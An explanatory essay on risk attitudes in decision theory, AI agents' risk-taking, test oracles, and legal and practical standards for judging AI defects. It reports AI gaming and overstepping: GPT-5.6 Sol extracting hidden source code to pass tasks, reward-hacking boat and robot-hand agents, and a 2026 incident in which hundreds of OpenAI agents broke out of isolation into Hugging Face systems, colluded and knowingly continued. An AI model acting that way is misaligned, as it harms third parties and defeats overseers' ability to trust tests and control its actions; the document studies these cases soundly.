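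Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a theory that permits these preferences. List the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of a bet is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent is certain to get at least the worst outcome, so the formula counts that outcome's utility in full. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of the improvement. The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's working example is r(p) = p², which gives improvements less weight, so the agent is risk-averse.

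If utility equals the amount of money, an agent with this attitude values the purchasing deal at 0 + 0.4² × £30,000 = £4,800 and declines it. An agent with a much milder attitude would also decline it, since raising probabilities to any power above about 1.2 makes the deal worth less than £10,000.

The square-root agent also valued the deal at £4,800. The two agents would agree about any deal that pays either a fixed sum or nothing, so we can't tell from a refusal whether an agent cares less about extra money or more about the worst outcome. Allais's bets can distinguish the two. An agent with square-root utility and no special weighting chooses B and D. If it also squares the probabilities, it chooses A and D, as most people do. With money measured in millions, A then scores 1 and B scores 0.992, while C scores 0.012 and D scores 0.022.

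### Whether such an agent can be exploited

Defenders of expected utility reply that a dealer can exploit anyone with these preferences. Suppose the agent that chooses A and D holds bet B. It prefers A, so it pays the dealer $1 to swap B for A. The dealer then draws a ticket and says only whether its number is 89 or lower. If it is, the agent gets $1 million, but B would have paid the same, so the agent has wasted $1. If the number is higher, A now offers a certain $1 million and B offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million. B scores (10/11)² × √5 = 1.85 and A scores 1, so the agent pays another $1 to switch back. Whichever ticket comes up, the agent would have been richer if it had kept B.

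Buchak answers that this trap works only on an agent that considers each offer separately. An agent that looks ahead will realise that it would change back, and can refuse the first trade. An agent that can stick to a plan can take A and keep it, so neither agent pays without gaining anything. She also argues that a risk attitude is a view about how best to pursue one's aims. Someone may reasonably think that securing a moderately good outcome serves her aims better than merely making an excellent one possible.

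The answer deals with the charge that the agent must lose money, but the agent that looks ahead ends up with B although it prefers A, because it can't rely on its own later choices. Some decision theorists regard that as a defect in itself. The finance director doesn't need to win this argument, because the square-root agent turned the deal down without breaking any axiom. Even the strictest defender of expected utility must therefore allow that refusing it can be rational.

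### Reasons that justify without requiring

Each of these rules recommends one answer to an agent with given preferences. Joshua Gert thinks that reasons often leave more than one answer open, because a reason can have two kinds of strength. Its requiring strength is its power to make failing to act on it irrational. Its justifying strength is its power to make an otherwise irrational action rational.

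Suikkanen (2004), in *Normativity of Reasons*, reports Gert's main example. You could save 40 children from starvation and illness by smuggling food and medicine through a war zone. Their need is enough to make risking your life rational. You might have the same chance of saving 40 children by giving $200 to charity, but people who keep the $200 are not usually irrational, even if they are selfish. If reasons had only one strength, saving the children would be roughly as important as not risking your life, and also as keeping $200. It would seem to follow that not risking your life is roughly as important as $200, which is absurd. Gert concludes that the children's need has great justifying strength but little or no requiring strength.

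We can apply the distinction to the purchasing agent if we count harm to the company as harm to the agent. The reason to avoid losing the budget has requiring strength, so risking it for nothing would be irrational. The possible £20,000 profit may justify the risk without requiring anyone to take it. If so, the developer can rationally favour the deal and the finance director can rationally oppose it, and either would be wrong to call the other's choice irrational.

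Suikkanen objects that benefits to oneself can have requiring strength too, because we suspect that someone is irrational if she ignores an obvious chance to gain. He also thinks we would question the sanity of someone who refused to throw a rope to a drowning man when doing so carried no risk and took hardly any effort. Gert responds to cases like the rope by saying that altruistic reasons may have some requiring strength, but much less than their justifying strength.

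Suikkanen seems right about obvious gains. If the deal returned £30,000 with probability 0.99, a purchasing agent that turned it down would look broken. This limits Gert's distinction but does not refute it. There can still be a range of deals that an agent may rationally either accept or refuse, between those it must accept and those it must refuse. A deal with a probability of 0.4 plausibly falls within that range, but Gert's distinction does not determine where the range ends.

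### Getting the odds wrong

Suppose instead that the true probability of success was 0.3, but the agent estimated it at 0.4. The expected return was then £9,000, so an agent that maximises expected money should have declined. The agent's estimate was a factual error. If 300 of 1,000 similar deals in the company's records paid out, anyone can establish that the estimate was too high, whatever they think about how cautious a company should be.

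An unusual risk attitude is not an error of this kind. Two agents may correctly estimate the probability at 0.4 and still choose differently, and no further fact about the deal would show that one of them was wrong. One way to tell the cases apart is to give the agent the correct odds. If it changes its decision, a wrong estimate probably caused the original choice. If it doesn't, its risk attitude may explain the choice, or it may have ignored or misunderstood the information.

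We can easily confuse an agent's attitude to risk with its estimates of probability if we infer them from its choices alone. An agent that refuses the deal may believe that the chance of success is 0.4 but give that chance a weight of 0.16. An observer who assumes that the agent maximises expected money would then wrongly conclude that it puts the chance below one third.

Some errors are also worse than others. The review *Brute Rationality* discusses Joshua Gert's example of a man who jumps off a roof because he believes he can fly. Gert calls the jump subjectively irrational because the man should have known better. He defines such an action as one that comes from a state that normally makes objectively irrational actions more likely by affecting how the agent forms intentions from its evidence and beliefs. An agent that overestimates the odds of every deal is probably in such a state,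 while one that trusted a single forged document might not be. The reviewer, Christian Miller, objects that what the man should have believed is a matter of objective rationality, and that his action may be perfectly rational from his own point of view.

### Whose attitude an agent should have

A person who gambles with her own money can follow her own risk attitude, but the purchasing agent gambles with the company's. Clatterbuck and colleagues set out three positions on how someone who acts for another person should treat risk:

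- On the deferential view, they should adopt the attitude of the person they act for.
- On the required view, they should adopt a particular attitude that comes from somewhere else, such as a theory of rational choice, the law or ethics.
- On the permissive view, they may adopt any reasonable attitude, including their own.

The right position depends partly on what the agent is for. If it is a proxy that writes letters and arranges meetings in someone's name, it should behave as that person would. If it is an off-the-shelf tool, its owner may care only about results, and the developer may set its attitude to risk or offer a choice of several, as banks offer cautious and adventurous investment funds.

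Whether a large risk is a mistake also depends on why people's risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's pension on one wild bet, and wins. The client has lost nothing she values if her caution was only a strategy for getting money, but she has lost something if she also cared about not having her pension gambled with. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the deferential view suits people who also care about not being exposed to such gambles.

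Most agents that deferred to people's attitudes to risk would be cautious. In experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, between 56 and 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the conditions. But people's attitudes also change with the wording of the choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. A deferential agent cannot copy both attitudes, so its developers must decide which one it should follow.

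Deference also has limits. Some drivers like to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, but a self-driving car shouldn't copy them. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend guardrails that prevent an agent from adopting attitudes that would expose its user or other people to unreasonable risk. They don't specify what makes an attitude unreasonable.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an artificial agent represents its individual user, or its designers or a regulator acting for society. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that whether designers should allow for risk aversion depends partly on the answer. Suppose a developer sells the purchasing agent to 1,000 companies, and each copy stakes £10,000 on a separate deal with the same odds. Together the companies can expect £12 million back from £10 million, with less than a one in 10,000 chance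 of losing money overall. A regulator who cares only about the total has little reason to forbid the stakes. But about 600 of the companies will lose their whole budgets, so each company has a good reason to want a more cautious agent.

More recent proposals would make agents cautious whatever their users want. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to value extra resources less the more they have, so that they would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. If such a system turned out to have bad aims, it would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion, so people could often pay it not to rebel. Forethought points out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, as with the square-root agent. The drawback is that these systems may avoid the risks that useful work sometimes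 requires.

It is less clear whether developers can reliably train such an attitude. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave like it. The models did about as well on a test of risk aversion as models trained on that type of question, and two of the four did better in unfamiliar situations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* identifies a harder problem, which is that developers can feasibly train a model only on low-stakes choices, but its caution must carry over to stakes far higher than any in its training.

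### How language models take risks

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake with probability 0.3, so a player loses 10 per cent of each stake on average. The purchasing deal has the same odds when the agent overestimates it. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each started with $100 and could stop at any time. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it could bet any amount from $5 to $100.

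The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 per cent of games with fixed bets, and in 5 to 72 per cent when they could choose their bets. Larger bets did not fully explain the difference. In another experiment, LLaMA went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it chose one stake of up to $70 and had to keep it, but in 85 per cent when it could choose again every round. The models also tended to stake a larger share of their money after a loss.

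In a separate investment game, Lee and colleagues told some models to set their own targets, which raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent. These models also chose the most variable gamble more often. Its expected loss was the same as that of the least variable gamble, so this looks like a change in attitude to risk. But many of the models later raised their targets, and so did not keep to their own plans.

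The slot machine results are harder to classify. Some prompts left out the odds, so the models may have misjudged them, and the riskiest players' reasoning contained familiar fallacies about luck. But telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the difference between fixed and chosen bets, which suggests that they could have played better. The results probably reflect both miscalculation and a taste for risk.

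In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate misjudging a risk from being willing to take it. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and investing money. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. If two models give a situation the same rating but one acts more boldly, they differ in their attitudes to risk, not in how they perceive it.

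Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a stable risk attitude. That is plausible, but the order is the same across tasks only when they leave out Grok 4, and five models are very few. In the drone task the models rated the danger after they had finished flying, so those ratings may not have guided their decisions. The researchers also didn't analyse whether the models' estimates of the facts were right, so they did not rule out miscalculation.

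Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested newer models. In the basic test, a model chose between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a certain sum of 5 to 15 tokens. The certain sum at which a model switches away from the gamble measures its attitude to risk, and a lower sum means more caution. A model that cares only about the average payoff switches at about 9.5 rather than 10, because the certain sums rise in whole tokens.

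OpenAI's full-size models moved from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Some of the earlier caution seems to have been a failure to calculate, since older models came closer to 9.5 when they could reason before answering. Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. Five of nine models switched at clearly different points:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
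|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The switching points of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B stayed close to 9.5 whoever benefited. The extra caution on behalf of people looks like an attitude, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who benefits. It is also what an agent should show on the deferential view, given that most people are risk-averse. But Opus 5's switching point also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the certain sums appeared all at once or one at a time, which should not matter.

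Both models were also more cautious with larger sums when the gambles were in dollars. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8 per cent less than the average to avoid the risk. For Opus 5, this discount rose from about 5 to 15 per cent. A company that tested either model only with small sums would therefore underestimate its caution with large ones.

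None of this shows whether newer models gamble as the older ones did on the slot machine. Lee and colleagues left the largest models to future work. Mikaelson and colleagues found little appetite for risk in recent models, but they used separate bets with even odds, so no model could raise its stake after a loss.

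## What a test for defects has to assume

A measurement of an agent's caution is a test only if there is a rule for what counts as passing. Mikaelson and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 would give up a 50% chance of 20 tokens for a guaranteed 7.57, but the figure does not show whether 7.57 is too low. Software engineers call such a rule a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour.

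### The oracle problem

Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but someone still has to decide whether the outputs are right. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that often nobody can, because people write many programs to find answers they don't already have. An astronomer who writes a program to predict a comet's position in 300 years has no list of correct positions to check it against. Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is correct, or if finding the correct output is too difficult in practice. One partial remedy is for two teams to write the program separately and compare results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong, but the results may agree because both teams made the same mistake.

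An oracle can itself be wrong in two ways. Barr and colleagues write G for the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and D for the oracle the tester actually has:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that any behaviour a that passes the test is acceptable.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that any acceptable behaviour passes the test.

OpenAI's researchers in effect used the CoastRunners score as an oracle for good racing. The oracle was unsound because a boat that went in circles scored well.

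These definitions assume that there is a right answer. Barr and colleagues accept that nobody can know G except in trivial cases, but the comet will still have a definite position in 300 years. Even someone who knew every fact about the purchasing agent's deal could not say whether it should stake the £10,000 until the company had decided how cautious it wants to be. Barr and colleagues briefly consider treating human judgement as the ground truth, and remark that correctness would then be "a subjective human assessment". Better calculation can help a tester predict the comet's position, but it can't replace the company's decision about how much risk to accept.

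### Checking against a specification

The most direct and most studied test compares what an agent does with a specification, a written statement of what it is supposed to do. Of the 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 were about oracles based on specifications. Such a test finds departures from the specification very reliably, and a computer can often run it without help. But it misses whatever the specification leaves out, and it can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong. The developer or the customer usually writes the specification and so sets the standard.

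Most testers in industry have no formal specification, so researchers have tried to derive one from the program. A tool called Daikon runs a program many times, notes the regularities that hold in every run, and treats them as rules for later versions. This is useful if the program already works. But if engineers applied the method to the boat agent, one of the rules would be that the boat never crosses the finish line, and a later version that won the race would be flagged as defective. People can remove bad rules by hand, but in one study that Barr and colleagues cite, they misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

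### Checking against a harm threshold

A tester can instead ignore what the agent was for and ask whether it causes, or could cause, more than a certain amount of harm. Ordinary software testers take a similar shortcut when they treat a crash as a fault in almost any program without reading its specification. But Barr and colleagues point out that crashing may be the desired behaviour in a system designed to find crashes.

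AI companies use thresholds of this kind when they decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines a "Critical" level of ability at AI self-improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently judged in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this level, but it was applying a threshold that OpenAI had written.

Tests for harm can catch dangers that nobody thought to forbid. They miss harmless oddities, such as a dispatch agent renaming its vehicles after vegetables, and can easily miss rare disasters. If an agent causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 runs, a tester who watches 100 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe (0.999¹⁰⁰). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe. Someone must also decide which rate matters,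 and that depends on who would suffer and what the agent is worth to them.

### Checking related answers against each other

When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can still check whether an agent's answers fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea as a rule about a model f:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If the questions x₁, x₂ and so on are related in the way P describes, the model's answers must be related in the way Q describes. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through. If the model gives 40 per cent for getting through, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

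Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 6.1 per cent of 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.1 when the researchers rotated or reflected the board, and in 0.09 per cent it changed by more than 0.5. Letting the program examine eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers searched for failures deliberately instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many.

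In an earlier test, the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave inconsistent forecasts of sporting records. Daniel Paleka and other researchers developed the method further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured inconsistency by how much a trader could gain by betting against a model's forecasts, as in a Dutch book. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, which makes the check useful before the outcomes are known. But a model can be consistent and still wrong. If the purchasing agent believes that a deal has a 0.4 chance of success and a 0.6 chance of failure, its beliefs are consistent even if the true chance of success is 0.3.

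Whoever chooses the relations P and Q sets the standard. In chess, the rules leave little to choose. The right choice is less obvious in another of Fluri and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. They counted it as a failure when adding a crime to a suspect's record made him more likely to get bail. Nearly everyone would agree, but because of a view about how judges ought to treat suspects, which logic alone doesn't require. The same choice arose over circular preferences, where the examiner has to decide which differences between outcomes may matter.

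### Asking people

When no document or rule is good enough, a person has to look at what the system did and decide whether it behaved correctly. Barr and colleagues call the human tester the final source of information for an oracle, because people know unwritten expectations and norms. Anyone who watches the boat agent for a minute can see that it isn't racing, even without seeing its reward function.

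Human raters miss defects they can't see or understand. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by rewarding attempts that people preferred. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. Raters can also reject good behaviour, as the commentator nearly did with AlphaGo's move.

The organisers of the test choose the raters and write their instructions, so they strongly influence the standard. Averaging the ratings can conceal this influence. If ten people from the finance department call the £10,000 stake reckless and ten developers call it sound, its average rating is 50 per cent, a view that none of the raters holds.

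### The boat agent and the purchasing agent under four tests

The table shows the result of applying each kind of test to the two running cases. Some verdicts are conditional because OpenAI did not report a consistency test of the boat agent, and the purchasing agent is invented.

| Test | Boat agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Fails "finish the course". Passes "outscore human players". | Passes "take any deal worth more than it costs on average". Fails "never stake the whole budget on one deal". |
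| Harm threshold | Passes "injure nobody and damage nothing", since the fires are only in the game. | Passes "injure nobody". Fails "accept at most a 5 per cent chance of losing the budget", since the chance is 60 per cent. |
| Consistency | Passes if it circles the other way in a mirror image of the lagoon. | One stake can't fail. The agent fails if it refuses the same deal when the company describes it as a 60 per cent chance of loss. |
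| Human raters | Fails if the raters expect a race. Passes if they are looking for high scores. | Probably fails with the finance department and passes with the developers. |

A tester who used only the harm threshold and the mirror image might approve the boat agent without learning that it never finishes the race. Its circling is harmless and may be consistent, so a test can fault it only if the test includes the aim of racing. Human raters are likely to assume that aim without being told, but someone has to remember to write it into a specification.

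The boat agent might also fail the mirror test because its network has only seen the lagoon from one side and steers badly when everything is reversed. Few people would call that inconsistency a defect if the game never shows a reversed lagoon.

For the purchasing agent, the two specifications give different results on a single stake, and so do the two harm thresholds. More evidence about the stake would not resolve either difference, because nobody disputes the 60 per cent. The consistency test needs evidence about the agent's other decisions. It is the only one of the four tests that could find a fault both the finance director and the developer would accept, because neither wants an agent whose decisions depend on how someone words the deal.

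### When cheating counts as success

Even a single test can give very different results depending on how the testers score doubtful cases. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

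| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a test's result. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats successfully three times. Its success rate is 4/10 = 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 4/7 = 57 per cent if the testers discard the cheating attempts, and 7/10 = 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is too long for the model under the first rule and within its reach under the other two.

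Each rule suits a different purpose. For a customer who wants working software, cheating is failure, because a model that copied the answer to the test has not produced that software. Someone worried about security may want to know how far the model can get by any means, so for them successful cheating is evidence of ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so that rule is not neutral either.

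METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may result from the instructions as well as the model.

### Explanations of the Hugging Face incident

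In July 2026 OpenAI's agents cheated on a much larger scale while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent can exploit a weakness in a given piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published the results of a joint investigation with Redwood Research, another research group.

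OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the technical report, explains the agents' behaviour mainly by their training and surroundings. It identifies four patterns: agents cheated for higher rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI illustrates the cheating with the circling boat. It found that complex cheating was reinforced and became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and says this may have contributed to the incident. It also believes that the agents began communicating because other training had taught them to work in teams.

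OpenAI also blames its own precautions. It had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products to these tests, and it estimates that its monitoring system would have triggered an alert more than a day before the break-in. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a system's aims match what people want from it) as of security.

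METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. It used AI systems to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
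|---|---|
| To reach the program that would score them, or learn about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared resources or login details | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Because another agent had given them the job | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since a model may not write down everything that influenced it. But several agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In late July, before METR's report, Fortune (2026) described the AI as not knowing that it was hacking. METR's evidence suggests that many of the agents did know.

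OpenAI and METR differ somewhat about the motive. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, whereas METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. This is largely a difference of emphasis, since OpenAI also describes the interest in the scorer. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope of METR's investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), so METR's relative silence about them doesn't mean it thought them unimportant.

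The explanations can all be true. A burglary may happen because the burglar grew up among thieves, wanted money and found the door unlocked. Likewise, training may explain why the agents were inclined to cheat, their reasoning may explain why they chose this target, and the missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped them. The attack was a choice in the modest sense of the word, because it followed from the agents' aim of getting a passing score. It was also a malfunction by the standard of their assigned task, which did not include attacking Hugging Face.

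The benchmark was arguably partly at fault. METR found that many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which the benchmark's developers had not realised. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The attack was also pointless by the agents' own standard, because most of them already had an answer that would have passed. They kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version didn't. Correcting that belief might have prevented this attack while leaving the agents just as willing to cheat. A test that only counted attacks would then have missed that willingness.

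After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The model alone could therefore fail a harm threshold that the whole product passes, so testers have to say which one they tested. Behavior also varied among agents. Some read about the attack and refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical". A tester who watched only those agents would have judged the model too favorably.

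According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Such investigations would help engineers decide what to change. But companies must decide which behaviour counts as an incident before they know what to investigate, so the investigations would not settle that question.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international panel of experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside reliability problems. Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. A system might do this skillfully and without any part of it breaking. Calling it a malfunction makes sense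 if the standard is what people want from AI systems, and the category helps separate such cases from those in which a person uses AI to do harm. But the classification doesn't show that such a system would have made an error by its own standards.

### How the law defines a defect

Courts have to choose a standard to decide whether someone gets compensation. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after release, but it cannot find a product defective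 merely because a better one exists.

Under the directive's preamble, courts should consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular person expected. People can be entitled to more than they actually expect. If everybody had grown used to chatbots that give dangerous medical advice, they might still be entitled to something safer. A judge therefore needs facts about the product and its users, but also has to decide how much safety they are owed.

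In 2015, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an unusually high risk of failure, even if nobody had shown that the pacemaker itself was faulty. The same reasoning would suit software, since every copy of a program has the same faults.

American law varies from state to state, but courts commonly use some version of three tests:

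- Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- Under the malfunction test, a court may infer a defect from the accident itself, without knowing exactly what went wrong. The accident must be of a kind that usually results from a defect, and the evidence must make other causes unlikely. If a new toaster catches fire the first time someone uses it, for example, the owner need not identify the faulty part.

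The consumer-expectation test resembles a test by human raters, with a judge or jury speaking for ordinary consumers. It works poorly where consumers have no clear expectations. In 1994 the Supreme Court of California limited it to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Few people have such experience with artificial agents.

The risk-utility test compares harms with benefits, and the purchasing agent shows how much judgement this can involve. Suppose the developer could have limited each stake to £1,000. The most the company could lose on the deal would fall from £10,000 to £1,000, but its expected profit would fall from £2,000 to £200. A court can establish these figures as facts, but it must then decide whether removing a 60 per cent chance of losing £10,000 is worth giving up £1,800 in expected profit.

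To apply the malfunction test, people need some knowledge of what normally happens. They have used toasters long enough to know that toasters don't usually catch fire unless something is wrong with them. But they may not know whether a strange purchase by a new kind of agent usually comes from a defect, a misleading web page or a bold but sensible strategy.

Courts would probably never apply these tests to the purchasing agent. The EU directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury and damage to private property. American courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law. The company would have to argue that the agent was not what the developer had promised, so the dispute would again depend on a specification. The boat agent harmed nobody, so there would be nothing to compensate. Inconsistency is not in itself a defect under any of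 the legal tests.

### Why safety criteria remain disputed

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that mathematics alone can't settle what counts as safe. Every AI system needs an agreed definition of what would make it safe, but some existing proposals locate safety in the technical design, some in the conditions in which the system operates, and others in what its users experience.

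Under normative uncertainty, the right standard exists but the agent doesn't know it and has to learn it. For example, a company may have a settled policy on risk that nobody told its purchasing agent about, and the agent could learn the policy from past decisions. Under normative indeterminacy, people have not yet established any standard for the situation. This would be the case if the company had never considered how much an agent may risk. A developer who then trained the agent on the finance director's past choices would be making the policy while appearing to discover it.

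Even after careful thought, people may not find one best standard. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options differ greatly in kind and neither is better, but they aren't equal either, so it can matter a great deal which one we choose. Chang was thinking mainly of one person's decision, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups, whose members also have different interests and amounts of power. They conclude that developers should give the people affected by a system a way to influence its criteria throughout its development.

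This explains well why the finance director and the developer can agree on the facts and still disagree. It is less helpful to a tester who needs an answer soon. Deliberation may take a long time, or produce a standard that favours whoever argued most persistently. Dobbe and colleagues call deliberation the goal of AI safety, not just a procedure for achieving it. That seems too strong, since prior discussion is little consolation to people injured by an unsafe system. Discussion is valuable partly because it can reveal harms that the developers overlooked, and a test can later show whether the resulting standard prevents them.

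### What a test report should state

Even when people disagree about which standard to adopt, engineers can test an agent objectively against a chosen one, provided that it is as precise as the height limit a judge uses to measure dogs at a show.

Many standards are less precise than that. A rule against "unreasonable" stakes leaves the tester to make a value judgement in every case. Precise rules can also depend on earlier judgements, as METR's estimates depended on what counted as cheating. The answer is to make those judgements visible, so that readers who disagree with them can see what difference they make. A test report should therefore state:

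- which standard the testers used, who chose it and why it suits the agent's intended use
- exactly what they tested, including the agent's instructions, surrounding software and safeguards
- how they scored doubtful cases, and how other reasonable ways of scoring them would change the result
- how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the result is
- which kinds of fault the test could not have detected
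- who paid for the test, and who could change or block the report.

METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol defines cheating, gives the results of all three ways of scoring cheating, and explains why none is reliable. It also discloses that OpenAI reviewed the text before publication and had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

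A much shorter report on the purchasing agent could include the fact that it staked more than a fifth of its budget in 40 of 500 simulated deals, and that the finance director set the limit at a fifth because the company could not recover from a larger loss. The developer could still argue that the limit is too cautious, but he would have to accept the count of 40 unless he repeated the test and showed that the count was wrong.
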